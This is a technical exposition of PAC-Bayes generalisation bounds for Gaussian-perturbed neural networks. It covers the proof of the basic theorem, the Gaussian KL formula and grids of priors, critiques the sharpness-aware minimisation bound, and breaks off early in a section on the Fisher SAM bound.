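# PAC-Bayes bounds for Gaussian-perturbed predictors with a worst-case term over a KL ball

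## Randomised predictors and the PAC-Bayes bound

A PAC-Bayes bound is a theorem in statistical learning theory that limits how badly a trained model can do on new data, given how well it does on its training data. "PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct", meaning that the limit holds with high probability and up to an error term. "Bayes" refers to two probability distributions over models, which take the Bayesian names prior and posterior. The bounds apply to randomised predictors. The usual way to randomise a neural network is to add Gaussian noise to its trained weights.

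Some of these bounds also replace the training loss with its worst value in a neighbourhood of the trained weights. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (2020) introduced a training method that seeks weights whose loss stays low throughout such a neighbourhood, and its appendix gives a bound of this kind for an ordinary ball in weight space. Later work defined the neighbourhood by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. All of these results depend on one theorem about randomised predictors and on its assumptions.

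### Why counting weights fails

A learning algorithm receives a training set S of n labelled examples drawn independently from an unknown distribution D. A loss function gives each prediction a score between 0 and 1, for example 0 if it is right and 1 if it is wrong. For a network with weights v, the empirical loss L_S(v) is the average loss on the training examples, and the population loss L_D(v) is the expected loss on a fresh example from D. The difference L_D(v) − L_S(v) is the generalisation gap. *Basics of generalization theory*, a set of Princeton lecture notes, describes how to estimate this gap directly on held-out labelled data. Researchers still prove bounds to learn which properties of a network or training method keep the gap small.

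For a single network v chosen before the data arrive, Hoeffding's inequality for averages of independent bounded quantities gives L_D(v) ≤ L_S(v) + √(log(1/δ)/(2n)) with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training set. Here δ is the confidence parameter and log is the natural logarithm. With n = 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the extra term is about 0.012.

A trained network does not qualify, because training picks it for its low empirical loss, and among many candidates some will have a low empirical loss by luck. The standard fix is the union bound, which says that the probability that any of M events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. If each of M candidates is allowed a failure probability of δ/M, the extra term becomes √(log(M/δ)/(2n)). For modest M the increase is small. Alquier (2024), in *User-friendly Introduction to PAC-Bayes Bounds*, proves the resulting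 bound in a few lines. The earlier version of that tutorial, *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (2021), calculates an extra term of 0.062 for 100 classifiers, 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05.

The same tutorial then applies the bound to a small neural network with 100 hidden units, input images of 100 × 100 pixels, and every weight restricted to −1 or +1. The network has 1,000,100 weights, so there are 2 to the power 1,000,100 possible networks. With 10,000 training images, the tutorial's formula gives an extra term of 5.9, although the tutorial prints 13.58. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the bound is vacuous. A million images would reduce the term to 0.59, which is still worse than a coin toss on a two-class problem. With 8 bits per weight instead of one, the term would be larger, because each weight would add 5.5 to the logarithm of the number of networks instead of 0.69.

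So any bound whose complexity term grows by a fixed amount per weight becomes useless once there are roughly as many weights as examples, and modern networks usually have more.

### Prior, posterior and the price of a predictor

We can divide the failure probability δ unevenly among the candidates in the union bound. Candidate v gets a share P(v)δ, where the weights P(v) sum to 1 and are fixed before anyone sees the data. The term log M then becomes log(1/P(v)), so the bound is tighter if training selects a candidate with a larger weight.

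With real-valued weights this breaks down again, since a continuous P gives any single weight vector probability zero and therefore an infinite penalty. PAC-Bayes bounds avoid this by replacing the single weight vector with a distribution over weights, called the posterior Q, which the learner may choose in any way after seeing the training set. The corresponding randomised predictor (also called the Gibbs predictor) draws new weights from Q for each input and outputs the prediction of the network they define. P is called the prior. Despite their names, neither distribution has to come from Bayesian statistics, and Tasdighi, Haussmann and colleagues (2025) warn in *Deep Actor-Critics with Tight Risk Certificates* that no likelihood need link the two. The prior only has to be independent of the data used in the bound and need not express anyone's belief.

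The price of Q is its KL divergence from P,

KL(Q‖P) = E_Q[log(q(v)/p(v))],

where q and p are the two densities and E_Q averages over weights v drawn from Q. The unit is the nat, the natural-logarithm counterpart of the bit. The divergence is zero when Q and P coincide, positive otherwise, and infinite if Q gives weight to a region that P rules out. It extends the earlier count. If P is uniform over M predictors and Q sits entirely on one of them, then KL(Q‖P) = log M, and the old charge comes back.

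### The theorem and its proof

Fix a prior P. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training set, every posterior Q satisfies

E_Q[L_D] ≤ E_Q[L_S] + √( (KL(Q‖P) + log(n/δ)) / (2(n − 1)) ).

The left side is the population loss of the randomised predictor. The first term on the right is its empirical loss, and the square root is the complexity term. This version appears in *Generalization bounds*, lecture notes by Mannor and Shalev-Shwartz (2010), with a proof that omits one step. Alquier dates the idea to work by Shawe-Taylor and Williamson in 1997 and by McAllester in 1998, and the sharpness-aware minimisation paper credits McAllester for the bound it starts from.

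The proof begins with an inequality that holds for any two distributions and has nothing to do with learning. For any function f of the weights,

E_Q[f] ≤ KL(Q‖P) + log E_P[exp f].

Subtracting KL(Q‖P) from both sides turns the left side into E_Q[log(exp(f)·p/q)]. Because the logarithm is concave, Jensen's inequality bounds this by log E_Q[exp(f)·p/q]. Multiplying by p/q and averaging under Q is the same as averaging under P, which gives the right side. This is the change-of-measure inequality, often named after Donsker and Varadhan, though *Exponential Stochastic Inequality* (2023) traces the formula back to Gibbs in 1902. For bounded f, equality holds when Q has density proportional to p·exp(f), so the inequality cannot be tightened in general. The posterior Q depends on the data in a complicated way, but after this step it appears only in KL(Q‖P), and the remaining term involves P but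 not Q.

Next comes a statement about one fixed weight vector v. Let Δ(v) be the generalisation gap L_D(v) − L_S(v) when that is positive, and zero otherwise. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability that Δ(v) reaches ε by exp(−2nε²). The proof needs this in a different form, as a limit on the average of exp(2(n − 1)Δ²) over training sets. Writing the average as an integral over the tail gives

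E_S[exp(2(n − 1)Δ²)] ≤ 1 + ∫ exp(−2nε²) · 4(n − 1)ε · exp(2(n − 1)ε²) dε,

with ε running from 0 to infinity. The two exponentials nearly cancel and leave exp(−2ε²). The integral of ε·exp(−2ε²) is 1/4, so the whole expression equals 1 + (n − 1) = n. This is also where the n − 1 in the theorem comes from. With n in its place the exponentials would cancel completely and the integral would diverge.

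Mannor and Shalev-Shwartz leave the integral as an exercise, and the web notes *PAC-Bayes bounds for generalisation error* write it out. The exercise covers any variable whose upper tail obeys Hoeffding's bound, but the claim can fail for such a variable because it might take large negative values, which the upper tail does not restrict. Replacing negative gaps by zero, as above, fixes this without weakening the theorem, which is only about population loss exceeding empirical loss.

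Now average over weights drawn from the prior. Because P does not depend on the training set, the order of the two averages does not matter, and E_S E_P[exp(2(n − 1)Δ²)] is also at most n. Markov's inequality says that a non-negative quantity with mean at most n exceeds n/δ with probability at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ over the training set,

E_P[exp(2(n − 1)Δ²)] ≤ n/δ.

This is the only probabilistic step in the proof, and the event does not depend on Q. The theorem therefore holds for all posteriors at once, including any that a learner finds by searching for a good bound.

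Setting f = 2(n − 1)Δ² in the change-of-measure inequality gives 2(n − 1)·E_Q[Δ²] ≤ KL(Q‖P) + log(n/δ). By Jensen's inequality again, (E_Q[Δ])² ≤ E_Q[Δ²]. Dividing by 2(n − 1) and taking the square root therefore gives an upper bound on E_Q[Δ], and hence on E_Q[L_D] − E_Q[L_S], which is at most E_Q[Δ].

Hoeffding's inequality assumes independent examples and a bounded loss. The second condition matters in practice because networks usually train on cross-entropy, the negative log-probability of the right label, which has no upper limit. Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, state the theorem for a loss with any finite range, and the range multiplies the square root. They also describe ways to give cross-entropy a finite range by keeping the predicted probabilities away from zero.

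Swapping the averages requires P to be independent of the data, and this assumption is the easiest one to break by accident. Suppose a network memorises 50,000 images whose labels are coin flips, and someone sets P equal to Q after training. The divergence is then zero, and if the empirical loss is also zero, the formula with δ = 0.05 gives an upper bound of about 1.2% on the error rate, although the true rate is 50%. Any method for improving the prior must preserve this independence, for instance by building P from part of the training set and computing the bound on the rest.

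There is a common alternative that leaves out the squares. Alquier's tutorial proves, for a number λ > 0 fixed in advance,

E_Q[L_D] ≤ E_Q[L_S] + λ/(8n) + (KL(Q‖P) + log(1/δ))/λ.

The best λ would turn the last two terms into √((KL(Q‖P) + log(1/δ))/(2n)), with no log n. But the best λ depends on Q, and therefore on the data, whereas λ must be fixed before seeing the data. Allowing this dependence loosens the bound, and in the squared version it adds the log n.

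### The tighter form

Hoeffding's inequality treats all bounded losses alike, yet an average of rare errors fluctuates much less than an average of errors that occur half the time. A sharper theorem takes account of this. For two numbers q and p between 0 and 1, let

kl(q‖p) = q·log(q/p) + (1 − q)·log((1 − q)/(1 − p)),

the KL divergence between two biased coins. Maurer (2013), in *A Note on the PAC Bayesian Theorem*, proves that for n ≥ 8, with probability at least 1 − δ and for all Q at once,

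kl(E_Q[L_S] ‖ E_Q[L_D]) ≤ (KL(Q‖P) + log(2√n/δ)) / n.

The proof has the same structure as before, but now uses the fact that, for any fixed v, the average of exp(n·kl(L_S(v)‖L_D(v))) over training sets is at most 2√n.

The inequality bounds the population loss only indirectly, so one has to invert it. As p increases from E_Q[L_S], kl(E_Q[L_S]‖p) increases steadily from zero. The bound on the population loss is the largest p for which kl(E_Q[L_S]‖p) ≤ b, where b is the right side of the inequality. This value has no closed formula in general, but bisection finds it in a fraction of a second. When the empirical loss is exactly zero, the bound is 1 − exp(−b).

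Going back to a square root is a matter of the inequality kl(q‖p) ≥ 2(p − q)². In Liao (2020), in *Notes on PAC Bayes*, the proof takes the difference of the two sides as a function of q. Its second derivative is 1/(q(1 − q)) − 4, which is never negative, and the function and its slope both vanish at q = p. The result is E_Q[L_D] ≤ E_Q[L_S] + √(b/2). How much the shortcut gives away depends on the empirical loss, as these values for b = 0.1 show:

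| Empirical loss | Bound by inverting kl | Bound by the square root |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.095 | 0.224 |
| 0.02 | 0.151 | 0.244 |
| 0.30 | 0.521 | 0.524 |

At a training error of 30%, the inverted form and the square-root form hardly differ. Near zero, where networks that fit their training data end up, the square-root form is more than twice as large. At zero empirical loss, the inverted form shrinks in proportion to b, so roughly like 1/n when the divergence is fixed, while the square-root form shrinks like 1/√n. A noisy network seldom reaches an empirical loss of exactly zero, so most Gaussian-perturbed predictors get a good part of this advantage but not all of it.

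The logarithmic terms matter much less than the divergence KL(Q‖P), which usually runs to thousands of nats for a network. For 50,000 examples, log(n) is 10.8 and log(2√n) is 6.1, while one of McAllester's early versions had (5/2)·log(n) + 8, about 35. Maurer's improvement is more visible in the confidence level. With 10,000 examples, it lowers a bound's failure probability from 1 in 100 to less than 1 in 10,000. Maurer also shows that for yes-or-no losses the average in the proof is at least √n, so this method of proof cannot remove the log n term entirely.

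### The divergence between two Gaussians

To compute the bound one needs KL(Q‖P), and for Gaussians it has an exact formula. Let the network have k weights. The posterior is centred on the trained weights w with noise scale σ, the standard deviation of the independent noise on each weight. The prior is centred on some w₀ fixed in advance, such as zero or the random initialisation, with standard deviation σ_P. For a single weight, the logarithm of the density ratio at the point v is

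log(σ_P/σ) − (v − w)²/(2σ²) + (v − w₀)²/(2σ_P²).

Under Q, the average of (v − w)² is σ², and the average of (v − w₀)² is σ² + (w − w₀)². Substituting these and adding up over all k weights gives

KL(Q‖P) = ½ [ kσ²/σ_P² + ‖w − w₀‖²/σ_P² − k + k·log(σ_P²/σ²) ],

where ‖w − w₀‖ is the ordinary Euclidean distance. When the two noise scales are equal, everything cancels except the distance:

KL(Q‖P) = ‖w − w₀‖²/(2σ²).

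The same calculation works when the noise differs between directions. If P and Q share a covariance matrix Σ, the divergence is ½(w − w₀)ᵀΣ⁻¹(w − w₀), so moving w away from w₀ in a direction with a lot of noise adds little to the divergence.

The formula for equal noise scales does not contain the number of weights. If training moves each of a network's million weights by 0.01, the squared distance is 1,000,000 × 0.0001 = 100, and with σ = 0.1 the divergence is 100/0.02 = 5,000 nats. For 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the complexity term is √(5,013.8/99,998), or about 0.22. A complexity term based on counting weights would be at least 1 here. Dimension still matters indirectly, because a million small movements add up.

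The formula also connects these bounds to flatness through σ. Halving σ to 0.05 quadruples the divergence to 20,000 nats and raises the complexity term to 0.45. Raising σ lowers both, but the added noise usually worsens the predictions and increases E_Q[L_S]. A network's sharpness can be measured by how much noise it tolerates before its empirical loss rises. A flat solution, whose loss hardly changes under perturbation, can take a large σ and so gets a small complexity term. In the early 2000s, Langford and Caruana used this tradeoff to bound the error of small trained networks with Gaussian noise added to their weights. Dziugaite and Roy revived the approach in 2017 for larger networks and obtained non-vacuous bounds.

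### A grid of priors

The cancellation above needs σ_P to equal σ. The posterior's noise scale σ can depend on the data, since the theorem covers every Q, but the prior's noise scale σ_P cannot. If σ_P is set to 0.11 in advance and the best σ turns out to be 0.10, the mismatch adds about 0.0085 nats per weight, or 8,500 nats for a million weights. This 10% error raises the total divergence from 5,000 to roughly 12,700 nats and the complexity term from 0.22 to 0.36.

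With hindsight the best choice is easy to find. Setting the derivative of the Gaussian formula with respect to σ_P² to zero gives

σ_P² = σ² + ‖w − w₀‖²/k,

and the divergence becomes (k/2)·log(1 + ‖w − w₀‖²/(kσ²)), or 4,975 nats in the example. But this σ_P depends on the trained weights, so the theorem does not allow it.

The solution is to fix a list of priors in advance and apply the theorem to each, allowing failure probability δ_j for the jth prior. If the δ_j sum to δ, the union bound ensures that all the statements hold together with probability at least 1 − δ, so one may pick the best prior on the list after seeing the data. *Systematic Investigation of Sparse Perturbed Sharpness-Aware Minimization Optimizer* (2023), which follows the sharpness-aware minimisation proof, gives the jth prior variance c·exp((1 − j)/k), where c is a constant fixed beforehand, and sets δ_j = 6δ/(π²j²).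 These sum to δ because the numbers 1/j² sum to π²/6.

Each variance on the list is smaller than the one before by a factor of exp(−1/k). As long as the ideal variance is not above c, some variance on the list exceeds it by at most that factor, and using that one instead adds at most half a nat to the divergence. The smaller allowance for the j-th prior also replaces log(n/δ) by log(n/δ) + 2·log(j) + 0.5. In the example with a million weights, if c is a hundred times too large, the right prior is about number 4.6 million on the list. The extra term is then 31 nats, compared with 8,500 nats for a slightly wrong guess.

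A single prior that mixes the whole family gives the same result. In *Learning Gaussian Processes by Minimizing PAC-Bayesian Generalization Bounds*, Reeb, Doerr and colleagues (2018) give member θ of the family a probability p_θ and show that the divergence from the mixture exceeds the divergence from that member by at most log(1/p_θ), because the mixture's density is everywhere at least p_θ times the member's. In their experiments, they rounded the logarithm of every prior parameter to two decimals between −6 and 6. This allows 1,201 values and adds 7.1 nats per parameter, and the rounding had virtually no effect on the predictions. The added term is small for a few parameters, but tuning a separate prior variance for each of a million weights would add 7.1 million nats, which would dominate the bound.

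### Two KL divergences

Bounds with a worst-case term, the largest empirical loss over a ball of perturbations, use KL divergence a second time to define that ball, and the two uses are easy to confuse. KL(Q‖P) appears in the complexity term, divided by the sample size, and measures how far training moved the distribution over weights from the prior. A larger KL(Q‖P) makes the bound looser.

Unlike KL(Q‖P), the divergence that defines a ball of perturbations affects the bound through the empirical loss, because a larger ball has a higher worst loss inside it. The radius is a free choice, and the divergence is measured from the trained model, without reference to the prior. The ball comes in two versions. A KL ball of predictions contains all weight vectors whose output distributions stay, on average over inputs, within a budget γ² of the trained model's outputs. A KL ball of weight distributions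 contains all distributions over weights within r nats of the posterior Q. The second is easier to confuse with KL(Q‖P), because both compare distributions over weights, but the ball is measured from Q rather than P.

KL(Q‖P) can be large even when the network's predictions do not change. Suppose a hidden unit is dead, meaning that it outputs zero on every input even when its incoming weights receive small noise, and training has moved one of its outgoing weights by 10. With σ = 0.1, this weight adds 100/0.02 = 5,000 nats to KL(Q‖P). The KL divergence between the network's predictions before and after the move is zero, so the move fits inside a KL ball of predictions of any radius.

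The worst-case term in these bounds varies the weights and keeps the examples fixed. Distributionally robust optimisation instead takes the worst loss over a ball of data distributions, often also a KL ball, to prepare a model for data that differ from the training data. Adversarial attacks change the input, for instance a few pixels of an image, rather than the weights. The population loss on the left side of the bound is still the loss on fresh, unaltered examples from the distribution that produced the training set.

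## The template: a worst case over an ordinary ball of weights

The simplest neighbourhood of a trained network with weights w is a Euclidean ball, which contains every weight vector w + ε where ε has length at most ρ. Pierre Foret and three co-authors proved a bound with a worst-case term over this ball in the appendix to *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, which introduced sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM). The proofs for KL balls adapt this proof and keep its assumptions and some of its weak steps.

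### The theorem

Take a network with k weights and n training examples, and fix a radius ρ before seeing the data. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training set, the trained weights w satisfy

L_D(w) ≤ max_{‖ε‖≤ρ} L_S(w + ε) + √( [k·log(1 + (‖w‖²/ρ²)(1 + √(log(n)/k))²) + 4·log(n/δ) + Õ(1)] / (n − 1) ),

provided that L_D(w) ≤ E_ε[L_D(w + ε)] for Gaussian noise ε. The maximum is the worst-case term and the square root is the complexity term. The symbol Õ(1) stands for 8·log(6n + 3k), which grows only logarithmically.

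The left side is the population loss of the trained network itself, with no noise added. PAC-Bayes bounds apply to randomised predictors, so to bound this loss the theorem needs the condition that adding noise does not lower the population loss. Foret and colleagues expect this to hold for a network at the end of training, though not for arbitrary weights.

The printed condition wrongly gives each weight noise of scale ρ. The proof uses a scale σ that is smaller by a factor of √k + √log(n), or about 6,000 for a network with 36.5 million weights. Neither version implies the other. *NCSAM* (Xu, Deng and Pang, 2026) rederives the theorem for training sets with some wrong labels and states the condition at σ, as the proof requires.

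They also state that the loss must lie between 0 and 1. The original theorem omits this condition, and the SAM paper allows any non-negative loss. Luo, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Eigenvalue Regularization Improves Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, describe the bound as effective only for the 0–1 loss. This is stricter than necessary, because the proof works for any loss between 0 and 1, and a non-negative loss with an upper limit of B only needs to be divided by B. Nguyen, Truong and colleagues (2024), in *Agnostic Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, also extend the theorem to bounded losses, but their printed version is far looser because it has no square root over the k·log term.

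### The proof up to the average loss

The proof applies the PAC-Bayes theorem to the posterior Q = N(w, σ²I) and the prior P = N(0, σ_P²I). The prior variance σ_P² comes from the list c·exp((1 − j)/k), and the bound for the jth variance is allowed to fail with probability δ_j = 6δ/(π²j²). Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, used a similar list with a free constant in place of k, and credited the idea to Langford and Caruana.

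The first variance on the list, c, has to be at least as large as the best one, σ² + ‖w‖²/k, which nobody knows in advance. The proof gets round this by discarding the cases in which the bound is vacuous anyway. The complexity term exceeds 1 whenever

‖w‖² > kσ²(exp(4n/k) − 1),

and the inequality then holds trivially, because the loss never exceeds 1. For all other weights, the best variance is at most σ²·exp(4n/k), so c = σ²(1 + exp(4n/k)) is large enough. The published proof writes ρ for σ at this point and switches to a smaller σ later, but the argument goes through with σ from the start.

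This c depends only on n, k and σ, which is why ρ must be fixed in advance. The SAM paper's tuning grid has six radii. Applying the union bound again allows a choice among them after seeing the data, and adds log 6, or 1.8 nats, to the complexity term.

Now let j be the largest whole number that is at most 1 − k·log((σ² + ‖w‖²/k)/c). The corresponding prior variance is at least the best one and exceeds it by a factor of at most exp(1/k). In the Gaussian formula for KL(Q‖P), the term (kσ² + ‖w‖²)/σ_P² is then at most k, so the −k cancels it, and log(σ_P²/σ²) is at most 1/k + log(1 + ‖w‖²/(kσ²)). This gives

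KL(Q‖P) ≤ ½[1 + k·log(1 + ‖w‖²/(kσ²))].

The list adds little to the bound. The index j never exceeds 2k + 4n, so log(n/δ_j) is at most log(n/δ) + 2·log(6n + 3k). With 36.5 million weights and 50,000 examples, the last term is 37 nats, while the complexity term reaches 1 only at about 100,000 nats.

Substituting all this into the PAC-Bayes theorem gives the tightest inequality in the SAM paper's proof:

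E_ε[L_D(w + ε)] ≤ E_ε[L_S(w + ε)] + √( [¼k·log(1 + ‖w‖²/(kσ²)) + ¼ + log(n/δ) + 2·log(6n + 3k)] / (n − 1) ).

The two logarithms at the end could be halved, since the PAC-Bayes theorem divides them by 2(n − 1). Both sides of this inequality are about the Gaussian-perturbed predictor, so it does not need the proviso about noise. The prior does not have to be centred on zero. If it is centred on the random initialisation w₀, the same argument gives ‖w − w₀‖ in place of ‖w‖. Dziugaite and Roy chose a non-zero centre for their own bounds.

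### From the average to the maximum

The next step connects the noise scale to the radius. The squared length of the noise, divided by σ², has a chi-square distribution with k degrees of freedom, and a tail bound by Laurent and Massart gives, for any t > 0,

P(‖ε‖² ≥ σ²(k + 2√(kt) + 2t)) ≤ exp(−t).

Setting t = ½·log(n) makes the right side 1/√n. The expression in brackets is then k + √(2k·log n) + log n, which is smaller than (√k + √log(n))². So if

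ρ = σ(√k + √log(n)),

the noise stays inside the ball of radius ρ with probability at least 1 − 1/√n.

For 36.5 million weights, 50,000 examples and the default ρ = 0.05 recommended by Foret and colleagues, σ is about 0.0000083. The typical length of the noise is σ√k, or 0.04997, and it varies by only about 0.000006 from one draw to the next. Almost all the noise therefore lies in a thin shell just inside the surface of the theorem's ball of radius ρ.

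Inside the ball, the empirical loss is at most its maximum over the ball. Outside it, the loss is at most 1. Hence

E_ε[L_S(w + ε)] ≤ (1 − 1/√n)·max_{‖ε‖≤ρ} L_S(w + ε) + 1/√n.

Combining this with the previous inequality and the proviso about noise proves the theorem, apart from one piece of rounding. To absorb the extra 1/√n, the last line of the published proof doubles the whole complexity term. Xu and colleagues keep the 1/√n separate and avoid the doubling. For a linear classifier with 1,000 weights, ‖w‖ = 1, ρ = 0.5, n = 50,000 and δ = 0.05, the three versions compare as follows:

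| Version | Empirical term | Added to it |
|---|---|---|
| Average inequality | average loss under noise | 0.098 |
| Maximum, with 1/√n kept separate | worst loss in the ball | 0.103 |
| Published theorem | worst loss in the ball | 0.196 |

The doubling is harmless in principle because one can leave it out. Replacing the average with the maximum loosens the bound more seriously and is also unnecessary. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2022), in *Towards Understanding Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, write that the extension to the worst case is "post hoc and only makes the bound less tight".

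A second-order approximation indicates how much this step can loosen the bound. Near a minimum, a small perturbation ε raises the loss by about ½εᵀHε, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. The average rise over the noise is about ρ²/2 times the mean eigenvalue of H, while the largest rise in the ball is ρ²/2 times the largest eigenvalue. Foret and colleagues measured a largest eigenvalue of about 24 in a conventionally trained image classifier, which gives a worst-case rise of 0.03 at ρ = 0.05. If, for illustration, 1,000 directions had this curvature and the loss were flat in all the others, the average rise in a network with 36.5 million weights would be 0.0000008, or 36,500 times smaller than the worst case.

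Luo and colleagues lose the same factor in another way. Their version of the theorem has no maximum, but it bounds the sum of the eigenvalues by k times the largest. The theorem also adds a remainder of Ck³σ³/6, where C is an upper limit on the third derivatives of the loss. At the σ that matches ρ = 0.05 in this example, the remainder is 4.6 million times C, so the bound is vacuous unless the third derivatives are tiny.

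The maximum is also harder to compute. Averaging over 10,000 noisy copies of the network estimates E_ε[L_S(w + ε)] to within 0.017 with 99% confidence. No comparable method exists for the maximum over a ball in millions of dimensions. Gradient ascent finds points with a high loss, but these give only a lower bound on the maximum, and a guarantee requires an upper bound.

### The training method that needs the maximum

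The theorem was meant to justify training networks by minimising the worst-case term plus a penalty on the size of the weights. At each step, SAM computes the gradient g of the loss on a small batch of examples and moves temporarily to w + ρg/‖g‖, the point in the ball where a linear approximation of the loss is highest. It computes a second gradient there and uses it to update the original weights w.

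The second gradient roughly doubles the computation needed for training. *Towards Efficient and Scalable Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (Liu, Mai and colleagues, 2022) shows that, to first order, the update amounts to gradient descent on L_S(w) + ρ‖∇L_S(w)‖, so it penalises steep slopes as well as high loss. The slope penalty comes from taking the maximum over the ball. Averaging over Gaussian noise leaves only the effect of curvature, because the noise is symmetric and the first-order changes in the loss cancel. The training method therefore depends on replacing the average with a maximum, which is also the step that loosens the bound.

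SAM also departs from the theorem in three ways. First, it replaces the complexity term with weight decay, a standard penalty proportional to ‖w‖². Foret and colleagues observe that the term's exact form depends heavily on the details of the proof, and some evidence supports treating that form as arbitrary. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study of more than 10,000 trained networks, which tested two measures that combine sharpness with the size of the weights in a fixed formula. Their rank correlations with the generalisation gap were 0.360 and 0.398, where 1 would be a perfect ordering. Cheng and colleagues found much better agreement when they kept sharpness and complexity as two separate quantities.

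Second, SAM takes the maximum separately for each batch, whereas the theorem uses a single perturbation for the whole training set. Giving each batch its own worst perturbation can only raise the average loss, so the theorem remains true with the batch version but becomes looser still. Third, a single gradient step may fall well short of the true maximum. Foret and colleagues trained networks on the CIFAR-10 image dataset with one to five ascent steps per update. At the end of training, the estimated rise in the training error rate within the ball was 0.17 with one step and 2.26 with five, apparently in percentage points, while the test error was 2.77% in both cases.

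### When the bound is trivial

The condition for discarding hopeless cases also reveals how small the weights must be for the theorem to have any content. In terms of the radius, Foret and colleagues write it as

‖w‖² > ρ²(exp(4n/k) − 1).

Whenever this holds, the right side of the theorem exceeds 1. One of the networks in their experiments, a WideResNet-28-10, has about 36.5 million weights, and the CIFAR training sets contain 50,000 images. With these numbers, 4n/k is 0.00548 and exp(4n/k) − 1 is 0.00549, whose square root is 0.074. At ρ = 0.05, the bound can be nontrivial only if

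‖w‖ ≤ 0.05 × 0.074 = 0.0037.

This is the norm of the whole weight vector, so a typical weight can be at most about 0.0000006. The published theorem doubles the complexity term and therefore requires a norm below 0.0019. If the typical weight were 0.01, the norm would be about 60 and the complexity term would be 51, or 102 with the doubling, while the loss cannot exceed 1.

The condition involves only the ratio of ‖w‖ to ρ, so a large enough radius would satisfy it. For this network, the radius would have to be at least 13.5‖w‖. A ball that large contains the trained network with the signs of all its output-layer weights and biases reversed, which lies at a distance of at most 2‖w‖. Reversing the signs turns the highest class score into the lowest, so this network is wrong on every example that the trained network gets right. With the 0–1 loss, the worst-case term is therefore at least 1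 minus the training error. For a network that fits its training data, the bound is then at least 1 even without the complexity term.

So no choice of radius can make the theorem informative for such a network. The argument holds whenever exp(4n/k) − 1 is at most ¼, that is, when there are more than about 18 weights per training example. It would no longer apply if the prior were centred on the initialisation, because a small ball could then be enough for a network whose weights moved very little in training. At ρ = 0.05, however, the total movement would have to be below 0.0037.

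The sign-reversal argument does not apply to the average inequality, which has no worst-case term. With a prior centred on zero, however, the average inequality has much the same problem, because the noise would have to be about 13.5 times as long as the weight vector, leaving little of the trained network.

The bound depends on the number of weights through the factor k in front of the logarithm, and the later versions by Luo, Nguyen and Xu and their colleagues all keep that factor. Sun and Lin (2026), in *Generalization of Sharpness-Aware Minimization with Interpolating Neural Networks*, avoid it by using algorithmic stability, which measures how much the trained weights change when one training example changes. They study networks with one hidden layer, train only the first layer of weights, and assume the classes are separable with a margin. When the hidden layer is wide enough, the expected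 generalisation gap shrinks roughly like 1/n, with no explicit dependence on the number of weights.

The main theorem only covers very small radii, though. For SAM with gradients computed on the full training set, ρ can be at most 1/(ηT²), where η is the learning rate and T the number of steps. With T = 50,000 and η = 0.1, that is 4 × 10⁻⁹, more than ten million times smaller than SAM's default radius. At such a radius SAM hardly differs from ordinary gradient descent, so the result is evidence about wide shallow networks but provides very little evidence about the worst-case term.

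## A KL ball of predictions: the Fisher SAM bound

The Euclidean ball in the SAM theorem limits the length of a weight perturbation, regardless of how much the perturbation changes the network's predictions. *Fisher SAM* (Kim, Li and colleagues, 2022) replaces the ball with a neighbourhood based on how much the predictions change, and adapts the SAM proof to it.

Suppose the network turns an input x into a probability distribution p(y|x,w) over labels y. The KL ball of predictions with radius γ contains every perturbation ε that satisfies

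E_x[KL(p(y|x,w+ε) ‖ p(y|x,w))] ≤ γ²,

where E_x averages over inputs. The worst-case term is the largest empirical loss L_S(w + ε) in this ball.

### Distance between outputs and distance between weights

Kim and colleagues illustrate the difference between distance in parameter space and KL divergence with a one-dimensional Gaussian whose variance is 1 + 0.001a, where a is a parameter. Moving a from 10 to 20 changes the variance from 1.01 to 1.02, and the KL divergence between the two distributions is 0.000024 nats. Moving the mean by 1, a tenth of that distance in parameter space, gives a divergence of about 0.5 nats, which is about 20,000 times as large.

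In neural networks, the weights can change a great deal without changing any prediction. Many networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights by some α > 0 and dividing its outgoing weights by α leaves every prediction unchanged. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) uses this symmetry to argue against the idea that flat solutions generalise better. If we shrink the first layer of a network with one hidden layer until its norm equals ρ, and enlarge the second layer to compensate, the Euclidean ball of radius ρ around the new weights contains a network whose first layer is zero. That network gives the same output for every input, so with ten equally common classes its error rate is 90%. The worst-case term for the 0–1 loss can therefore rise from near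 zero to at least 0.9 although the predictor is the same. The paper also shows that the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian can become arbitrarily large.

The exact KL ball avoids this problem because it is defined only by output distributions. If two weight vectors give the same predictions, the balls around them contain the same networks, so the worst-case terms are equal. Changing the coordinates, for instance by describing a weight vector by its length and direction, relabels the networks but doesn't change which ones are in the ball. *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization* (Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig, 2023) distinguishes these two cases. Rescaling a ReLU network is a symmetry, which connects two points of one weight space, while a reparametrisation describes the same point in two ways.

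An earlier method, adaptive SAM, is also unaffected by the ReLU rescaling, since it measures each perturbation relative to the size of the weight. But it doesn't account for how perturbations change the predictions, and as Kim and colleagues point out, it barely perturbs weights near zero.

The invariance has a drawback, because a ball that limits how far the predictions move also limits how far some losses can rise. One such loss is 1 − p(y|x,w), the probability of error for a classifier that samples its label from the output distribution. By Pinsker's inequality, the probability of any label changes by at most √(KL/2). If the ball constrains the average divergence over the training inputs, Jensen's inequality then limits the rise in L_S to γ/√2, or 0.071 at γ = 0.1, for every network, however sharp the loss is around its weights. This limit does not apply to the error rate of the top-scoring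 label, since a tiny change in the probabilities can flip a near tie.

### The Fisher approximation and its missing half

Searching the exact ball is difficult, so Kim and colleagues approximate it by an ellipsoid. The shape comes from the Fisher information matrix,

F(w) = E_x E_y[∇log p(y|x,w) ∇log p(y|x,w)ᵀ],

where the labels y come from the model's own distribution and not from the training set.

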